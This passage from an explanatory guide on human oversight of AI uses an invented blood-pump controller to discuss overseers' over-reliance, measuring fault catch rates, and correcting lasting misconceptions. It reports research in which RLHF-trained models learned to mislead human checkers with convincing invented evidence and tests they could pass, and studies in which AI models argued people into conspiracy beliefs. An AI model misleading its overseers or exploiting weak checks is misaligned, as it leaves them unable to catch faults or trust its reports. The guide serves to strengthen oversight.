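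An overseer who has approved many pump controllers may likewise stop opening the section on limits. This is another reason to state each limit in the same sentence as the claim it restricts. The approval form should include "refer to a specialist" as a standard option alongside "approve" and "reject". The organisation can then also count how often overseers refer right and wrong outputs, and see whether a new explanation changes those rates.

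### Training a model on human approval

The mix of faults that overseers face depends partly on how developers train the AI. Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly, including wrong ones that look right.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to measure the effect. They trained small models, which are now old, to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. The training rewards came from automatic stand-ins for human judges. People then checked outputs from before and after training, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. The models hardly got better at the tasks, but people accepted more of their errors:

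| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, rewarded by a model of human judgements on this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, rewarded by a model of general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, rewarded for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The human checkers put in at least as much effort after the models were trained as before, so carelessness doesn't explain the change. The trained models' wrong answers came with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read, contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for first, and could pass all the tests the checkers wrote.

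This result became widely cited, but a later test casts doubt on how it came about. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original code and found that the training had cut the passages short. In 86–88% of cases, the remaining text was not enough to answer the question. The reward model never saw the passage, and a model trained this way can learn only to sound right. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

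A rerun of one of the three settings, the one with general user preferences, used full passages instead of truncated ones, a newer model and a few other changes. Training raised the share of right answers from 49% to 72%, whereas the original had shown no improvement. The rerun had no human checkers, so nobody knows whether people would have accepted more or fewer of the remaining errors. With the truncation restored and the newer model kept, the share of right answers barely rose above guessing but didn't fall as the reward went up, so the truncation can't account for all of the original result.

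In a reply included in Chandna, Fluri and Carroll's *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original team argues that truncation is common in popular training software, and that withholding the passage from the reward model imitated people who have no time to check a long source. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, but think the original study greatly overstates the effect of that incentive in ordinary training.

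Both sides' results are consistent with a narrower conclusion, that training on approval is most dangerous when the approver can't check the answer. Non-expert overseers often can't. An organisation that uses its overseers' verdicts to improve the AI should therefore leave out verdicts on matters they couldn't check.

The invented pump rules show why this matters even if training improves the system. Suppose training removes three-quarters of the faults that look wrong in the pipe picture, leaving 15 of those and all 40 of the hidden ones. The controller is safer, with 55 faulty rules instead of 100, but 73% of them are now hidden. At the same catch rates as before, the board member would catch between 12 and 13 faults with the analogy and between 16 and 17 without it, so the analogy now does net harm. An explanation that helps overseers may therefore become harmful when the model is updated.

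### When an explanation makes checking cheap

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people accept wrong answers mainly because checking isn't worth the effort. A person who gets an answer from an AI can do the task alone, use the explanation to check the answer, or accept it with no effort. An explanation will reduce over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task. With many of the explanations in earlier experiments, checking took about as much effort as doing the task.

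They tested this with 731 people who had to find the right exit from a maze with the help of a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) describes the explanations:

- Turn-by-turn directions in words did not reduce over-reliance at any level of difficulty, because following them was as much work as solving the maze.
- A highlighted path on the maze, which made it visible when the AI's route went through a wall, did reduce it.
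- A path that changed colour where it hit a wall reduced it further, especially in the hardest mazes.

Even the highlighted paths made no difference in easy mazes, because people could see the way out themselves. Offering more money for right answers also reduced over-reliance.

These results support simplifying explanations, provided that the simplification also makes the AI's output easier to check. The pump explanation could include a graph of the pressure after a single increase in speed, with a mark where the controller next acts. A board member would see that the pressure was still rising at the mark, and could spot the fault without knowing anything about stretching, as long as the graph came from a test on elastic tubes and not from the AI's prediction of how the pressure responds.

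Everyone knows that a path through a maze may not cross a wall, but someone who thinks that vessels are rigid might see the climbing line and not realise that it matters. So somebody who knows the subject has to decide what to draw and tell overseers what a fault would look like. The maze experiments show that people will check when a check takes little effort and they understand it, but not what happens when people don't know what to check for.

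### Running the measurement

An organisation can measure its own overseers with a fairly small experiment:

1. Collect outputs like those the overseers will see, and have a specialist confirm which are right. Add faults to some of the others if there aren't enough real ones.
2. Use the audit of the explanation to sort the faults into those that it makes easier to see, those that it makes look fine, and those that it doesn't affect.
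3. Divide the overseers at random. One group sees the outputs alone and another sees them with the explanation. A third could see a different explanation, or a critic's objections as well.
4. Have everyone approve, reject or refer each output and say how sure they are.
5. Report agreement, referrals and confidence, and the catch rate for each kind of fault separately.
6. Estimate how common each kind of fault is in real work, and use this to work out the total.

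Separating the kinds of fault also makes harm easier to detect. With the invented catch rates, about 35 judgements of hidden faults in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 5%. Detecting the rise in total catches from 30% to 44% would take about 185 judgements in each group. Both figures apply only if the judgements are independent, so the organisation will need more judgements if each overseer judges several faults or if everyone sees the same few.

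The measured rates may still overstate how well overseers do in ordinary work. In Cohen and colleagues' larger experiments, 40% of the AI's answers were wrong, whereas an overseer of a good system may see one fault in several months and gradually stop looking. An organisation can test for this by slipping an occasional known fault into the ordinary queue of approvals, as long as someone makes sure that it never reaches the pump. A few planted faults a month take a long time to give a reliable rate, but this method measures what overseers do when they don't know they're being tested.

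## Finding and correcting misconceptions that last

Planted faults can show that overseers are missing a kind of error, but not why. If the reason is a misconception, whoever runs the oversight needs to know whether the misconception will fade by itself and how to correct it if it doesn't. Researchers have meant very different things by "lasting". Experiments on wrong AI explanations have tested people a few minutes later, experiments on conspiracy theories up to two months later, and experiments on childhood ideas about nature decades later. The experiments on AI explanations are the closest to oversight but cover the shortest time, and an overseer may go on approving pump rules for years after one briefing.

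### Why a corrected belief can keep its influence

Misinformation often continues to shape people's reasoning after it has been corrected, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. Suppose the hospital's AI reports that the pressure in a pump circuit dropped because of a leaking valve, then withdraws this explanation the next day because the valve was sound. A board member may remember the withdrawal but still suggest inspecting the valves more often when asked how to prevent another drop, because the correction removed their only explanation without providing a new one.

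*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) reviews this research and reports that even detailed corrections rarely remove the effect completely. People need another explanation to replace the original one, for example that a loose sensor gave a false reading.

Mistaken beliefs about how the world works can also persist alongside correct knowledge. In *Ghosts of Theories Past*, Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011) asked what happens to people's naive theories of nature once they learn scientific ones. According to Scientific American, their experiment, published in 2012, had 150 college students judge 200 statements and measured their speed and accuracy. Some statements agreed with intuition and others went against it. Shtulman and Young, in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, give the examples "bricks have weight" and "bubbles have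 weight". Both are true, but people were slower and less accurate with statements like the second. A later study by Shtulman included 48 adults with an average age of 65, and found that intuitive theories persisted more than four decades after people had learned the science.

So a board member who has learned that vessels stretch may still think of rigid pipes when approving a rule in a hurry. But the students' intuitions came from years of everyday experience, and an AI's comparison may not take hold as firmly after one reading. Slower answers also don't show that someone would miss a fault.

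### Wrong explanations, tested after the AI has gone

Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, tested directly whether a wrong explanation affects people once they no longer have the AI. They asked 160 people in the United States to sort photographs of buildings into three architectural styles, so that guessing would be right a third of the time:

1. Everyone read a description of each style and sorted six buildings alone.
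2. They sorted twelve more. Forty people again worked alone, and the other three groups of 40 saw a label from GPT-4o, which was always right. One of these groups saw only the label, one also read a correct explanation, and one read a wrong explanation.
3. Everyone sorted six new buildings without the AI.
4. They described each style in their own words.

The wrong explanations mentioned things that people could see in the photograph, but justified the label with characteristics of a different style.

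| What people saw in step 2 | Right before | Right in step 2 | Right afterwards, without AI | Score for descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 54.2% | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Label only | 51.6% | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Label and correct explanation | 58.8% | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Label and wrong explanation | 52.1% | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

(The first column comes from subtracting each group's reported gain from its final score.)

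The scores don't establish the claim in the paper's abstract that wrong explanations impaired people's ability to do the task. People who had read wrong explanations ended nine points below those who had read correct ones, which is about half a building out of six. This difference could be chance (p = .085), and a rough 95% interval runs from 20 points in favour of the correct explanations to one point in favour of the wrong ones. Wrong explanations also did not differ significantly from labels alone (p = .356).

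The starting scores weaken the case further. The group given correct explanations was nearly seven points ahead before anyone saw an explanation. It then gained 13.7 points, while the group given wrong explanations gained 11.2. Seeing the right label twelve times apparently taught people something even when the explanations were wrong. Spitzer and colleagues report that the data don't support their hypothesis about task performance.

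The written descriptions are better evidence of harm. People who had read wrong explanations described the styles less accurately than people who had seen only labels (p = .046), although the difference from those who had read correct explanations was not significant (p = .104). Some people probably chose the right style for a wrong reason. An overseer who does this will look competent until the wrong reason leads to a wrong decision.

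The whole study took people about 15 minutes on average, so it can't show whether a misconception lasts. Spitzer and colleagues also didn't test a remedy. People could open the correct description of each style throughout step 2, and some of those given wrong explanations may have used it to avoid being misled. Overseers who have only the AI's account could do worse.

### Repeating an AI's errors after it is withdrawn

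People can pick up an AI's errors without being given any explanation. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) reports experiments in which participants looked at pictures of tissue and decided whether each showed an invented disease. The answer depended on whether the picture had more dark or light cells, and everyone had to pass a practice round. Some participants then had help from a simulated AI that was right about most pictures but wrong about every one with 40% dark and 60% light cells.

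In the second experiment, with 199 people, those who had the AI's help got 35% of these pictures wrong. After the researchers withdrew the AI, they still got 18% wrong, compared with 5% for people who had never had it. In the third experiment, the error rate after withdrawal was 33%. People also carried the error over to new pictures with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer. In the second experiment, those who had used the AI classified 58% of these the way its error suggested, compared with 43% for those who hadn't.

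In the third experiment, 81% of participants said they had noticed the AI making mistakes. Among people who had first practised alone, the error rate on the 40/60 pictures rose from 7% to 37% when the AI's help began. Overseers may therefore adopt an AI's errors even if they were competent before it arrived or know that it sometimes fails.

Vicente and Matute describe a long-term influence, but the test without the AI came in the same session. They also suggest that people may have needed time to start looking carefully again. The answers to the new pictures suggest some learning as well, since the AI had never labelled any like them.

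A warning can reduce the problem. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, repeated the task with 198 people and told half of them beforehand that AI systems can be biased and make wrong recommendations. After the AI was gone, people who had read the warning got about 14% of the critical pictures wrong, compared with about 28% for people who hadn't. But the warning made no significant difference to how they classified the ambiguous pictures, and in a further experiment people who had read it still made more errors than people who had never used the AI. A warning like this is easy to give, so every overseer should see one before starting, although they won't learn from it what they have misunderstood.

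Rani and colleagues followed 67 people for a month. Participants judged whether news items were real or fake, discussed them with GPT-4o and then judged new ones alone. Accuracy rose by 21% with the AI's help, but on the new items it was 15.3% lower in week 4 than at the start. This is weak evidence that people lost a skill, because each person judged only four new items per session, and their accuracy before each conversation did not change significantly. It does show that good results with an AI's help are a poor guide to what people can do without it.

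### Naming the wrong belief and replacing it

A refutation text states a wrong belief, says that it is wrong, and explains what happens instead and why. Education researchers have generally found that students learn more from such texts than from texts that give only the correct account. This result fits research on continued influence, because the causal explanation replaces the one the reader has to give up. It also fits Chi's finding that students with a coherent wrong model can read a true statement without noticing that it contradicts their model.

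For the board member, "arteries are elastic" is a correction of the kind that is easy to accept and ignore. A refutation might read:

*You may expect the pressure to settle as soon as the pump changes speed, as it would in household pipes. It does not. Blood vessels stretch, so at first some of the extra blood goes into widening them. The pressure climbs as they fill and takes about six seconds to settle. A controller that checks after half a second will see a low reading even if the pump is already running fast enough.*

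(The six seconds come from the invented numbers used earlier for the faulty rule.) The last sentence connects the correction to the decision. Without it, the board member might learn about stretching and still approve the rule.

Refuting a misconception risks reinforcing it, because repeating a claim makes it feel more familiar and therefore truer, even to people who know the subject. Rani and colleagues also cite evidence that retractions can backfire when people's attention is divided. It is therefore sensible to state the wrong belief only once, immediately say that it is wrong, and give overseers the correction when they have time to read it, rather than in a pop-up during an approval.

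### Using several analogies

An organisation may not want to give up an analogy that helps overseers with most of their decisions. Spiro and colleagues propose keeping it and adding others, each chosen to correct something that the earlier ones miss or get wrong. Their worked example is the muscle fibre, which contains two kinds of filament. Tiny arms on one kind grip the other, pull it towards the middle, let go and grip again further along.

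| Analogy | What it adds | What it still misses or gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A rowing crew | Many small arms pull back and forth | Suggests that all the arms pull at once, and doesn't show that they pull towards the middle |
| Two crews facing each other in one boat | The pull is towards the middle | Oars slip through water, but the arms grip something |
| A turnbuckle, a threaded sleeve that draws two rods together | The filaments move inwards, and only so far | Has no arms |
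| Finger cuffs, a woven tube that narrows as you pull its ends | The fibre gets thinner as it stretches, and can stretch only so far | Doesn't show what produces the force |
| A galley in which someone calls out which rowers should row | Only some of the arms work on any one stroke | Doesn't show where the arms get their energy |

The two crews can replace the single crew because they keep everything that was right about it, but the turnbuckle has no arms, so it can't replace them. A learner has to keep several pictures in mind and know when to use each. Spiro and colleagues suggest combining them in one image and bringing forward whichever part suits the question. Someone thinking about overstretching, for example, would concentrate on the finger cuffs while the rowers stay faintly in the background.

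Sometimes one analogy should completely replace another. For heart failure, they suggest a dying car battery instead of a saggy balloon, because the problem is in activating the muscle.

The researchers had not finished formal tests of this method when they described it, and relied on informal experience that learners found it manageable. It also asks a lot of a person who has to approve one controller. But an approval form can do the work of choosing the picture, by printing the right comparison beside each decision. For the invented pump, a set might look like this:

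| Decision | Comparison to print beside it | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Should the pump slow down when its outlet is blocked? | Household pipes, where pressure builds up behind a blockage | Pipes don't stretch |
| May the controller raise the speed again after a moment? | A bath with the plug out, where the water rises slowly after you open the tap further | Bathwater drains away for good, but blood returns to the pump |
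| Should an alarm sound when the pressure rises more than the flow? | A loaded trolley that stops at every step and needs a new push each time | A trolley doesn't get wider when you push it |
| Should the pump speed up whenever the flow falls? | A garden fountain, which can only send up water that has fallen back into its basin | The basin doesn't stretch |

The bath shows why the rule is faulty. Suppose you want the water to reach a mark on the side. Every half second, you see that the water is still too low and open the tap a little further. By the time the water reaches the mark, the tap is much too far open and the level keeps rising. The controller does the same with the pump's speed.

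Each added analogy needs its own audit. It can help only overseers who understand the familiar thing it draws on, as Gentner and Gentner's experiment with reservoirs suggested. Before relying on the bath analogy, the organisation should ask a few overseers what happens to the water level when somebody opens the tap further.

People who already think they understand a subject may need more than a new analogy on a page. Brown and Clement (1989), in *Overcoming misconceptions via analogical reasoning*, analysed four tutoring interviews with students who had misconceptions, two of which produced a noticeable change. They suggest four things that may matter:

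- The student already has a correct idea to start from.
- Intermediate examples connect that idea to the subject.
- The student works through the comparison with a teacher, instead of just reading it.
- The student ends up with a new picture of how the subject itself works.

Four interviews can only suggest what to try. For the pump, a tutor could start with the bath, then describe a balloon fixed to a tap, with a small hole at the other end. When the tap opens further, the balloon swells first and the jet from the hole strengthens gradually. The tutor could finish with a blood vessel, which stretches along its whole length. At each step, the tutor would ask the board member to predict what happens before explaining it.

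### Correcting beliefs in conversation with an AI

Few organisations can provide a tutor for every overseer, so they may want to use an AI system. The best evidence that this can produce lasting change comes from research on conspiracy theories. In a 2024 experiment by Costello and others, people described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it, and an AI answered their reasons with evidence. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Rani and colleagues report that, in follow-up work, the effect disappeared when the AI tried to persuade people without giving counter-evidence. The same arguments also worked when people thought they came from a human expert.

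Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested the method within days of two attacks in the United States: the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 (472 people) and the assassination of Charlie Kirk in September 2025 (1,042 people). A conversation with the AI lowered people's belief in their own conspiracy theory by about seven points on a 100-point scale compared with an unrelated conversation, and by about six points compared with a list of the known facts. This supports correcting overseers through conversations that respond to their own reasons, not just by sending everyone the same page.

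They then tested whether the correction carried over to a new event, which is similar to asking an overseer a transfer question weeks later. Two months after the first attack on Trump, a gunman appeared on Trump's property. People who had discussed the first attack with the AI had about half the odds of thinking that the truth about the second would stay hidden from most people. In the follow-up to the Kirk experiment, with 872 people, the main planned comparison was of conspiracy beliefs about a church shooting, and the earlier conversation had no significant effect on them. The conversation did lower general conspiracy beliefs by about three points. So the evidence that a correction carries over is mixed, as it was for related questions after a debate.

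Another difference is that people often know that others reject their conspiracy theory, whereas the board member has no idea that anyone would dispute their belief about blood vessels. The board member might be easier to correct because they are less attached to the belief, but they won't bring it up, so the AI needs to start from their wrong answers and written reasons on a test. The AI that gave the misleading explanation may share the misconception, so a specialist should supply the correct account for it to use.

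### Whether AI can instil false beliefs that last

The same method can also strengthen false beliefs, at least for a few minutes. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had an AI argue either for it or against it. In the first study, with 1,092 people and a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. People also rated the AI that misled them as more informative and collaborative. In this respect they resemble an overseer who is grateful to have a gap in their knowledge filled.

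The false beliefs were easy to reverse. In a second conversation, the AI told people that it had misled them and rebutted each false claim. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to about six points below where it had started. But the researchers rightly corrected everyone within minutes, before the session ended, so their experiments can't show how long the false beliefs would have lasted. Nobody appears to have shown that an AI can instil a false belief as durably as it can remove one, and this would be hard to test ethically with beliefs that matter.

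An overseer's misconception could also escape correction because the AI's simplification may contain no false sentence, whereas the researchers knew which claims were false and could rebut each one. In another of their studies, with 818 people, they told the AI to use only accurate claims. The share of its checkable claims that were false fell to 5.9%, and it declined to argue for the conspiracy in about one conversation in seven. Belief still rose by 4.6 points on average. As in Barnes and Christiano's debates, true claims could suggest a false conclusion. A correction therefore has to address the overall impression the sentences create, not just the accuracy of each one.

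The models had instructions to mislead, which an overseer's AI would not normally have. Newer models also differed greatly when told to argue for a conspiracy theory. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in it by 16 to 23 points, while GPT-5.2 mostly argued against it and lowered belief by 14.

### When to retest overseers

No study shows how often overseers need retesting. The schedule below is a starting point, for misconceptions that an audit of the explanation has predicted or an earlier test has found:

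| When | What to do |
|---|---|
| On the day of the briefing | Test overseers straight after they read the explanation. Correct misconceptions with a refutation and a better comparison, and discuss each person's reasons with them. |
| A week later | Ask new transfer questions, without the AI, the explanation or the correction in view. |
| One month and three months later | Test again with different cases, including some that need the same idea in another setting. Compare the answers with how each person handled planted faults. |
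| Before a rare or dangerous decision | Ask two or three questions about the properties that this decision depends on. |
| After a change of model, explanation or type of decision | Audit the explanation again, and start again with a pre-test. |

The test after a week is meant to catch corrections that worked only because the text was fresh in people's minds. The best evidence on AI conversations covers only about two months, so an organisation that relies on a correction for longer has to check for itself whether it still works. If overseers make a particular decision only twice a year, a test shortly before each one is more useful than a monthly test.

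Testing takes moderate effort. Giving 40 overseers four ten-minute tests a year, each with three questions, would take about 27 hours of their time in total. A specialist who spent a minute on each written reason would need another eight hours.

Suppose that, as in the earlier invented test, 20 of the 40 gave the rigid-pipe answer after reading the explanation. Right after a correction, only 4 of them still do, but a month later 11 of them do. At least 7 of the 16 people whom the correction seemed to help have gone back to the pipe answer, and a test given only on the day of the correction would have missed this. Tests also remind people of what they learned, so an organisation that wants to know how long a correction lasts by itself should leave some overseers out of the earlier retests.

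### Signs that a correction has failed

An overseer's total score may hide a failed correction. Whoever reviews the tests should look for these signs:

- The overseer can repeat the correction but still gives the pipe answer in a new case. They may say that vessels stretch and then expect the pressure to settle at once after the pump slows down.
- They choose the right answer for a wrong reason, for example that the motor is slow.
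- They answer correctly when they have time, but the old answer returns in the ordinary rush of approvals. Planted faults show this better than a test does.
- They do well with the AI and badly without it.
- They catch more faulty rules but also reject more sound ones. The correction may have made them suspicious without teaching them how to tell the two apart.
- They stop giving the pipe answer but remain just as sure of a different wrong one.

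A person who moves from a confident wrong answer to "I don't know" has made progress if they then refer the decision to someone who does know.

If one overseer returns to the misconception, it is sensible to ask about their reasons. If many give the same wrong answer, the explanation is probably at fault, and the organisation should rewrite it for everyone before correcting people one by one. If an overseer keeps returning to the wrong answer after a second correction, it is safer to stop relying on their understanding of that point. The form can state the consequence, software can check how long the controller waits between increases, or a physiologist can review every rule of that kind. Until one of these is in place, someone should recheck the rules the overseer has already approved, because the same misconception may have let other faulty rules through.
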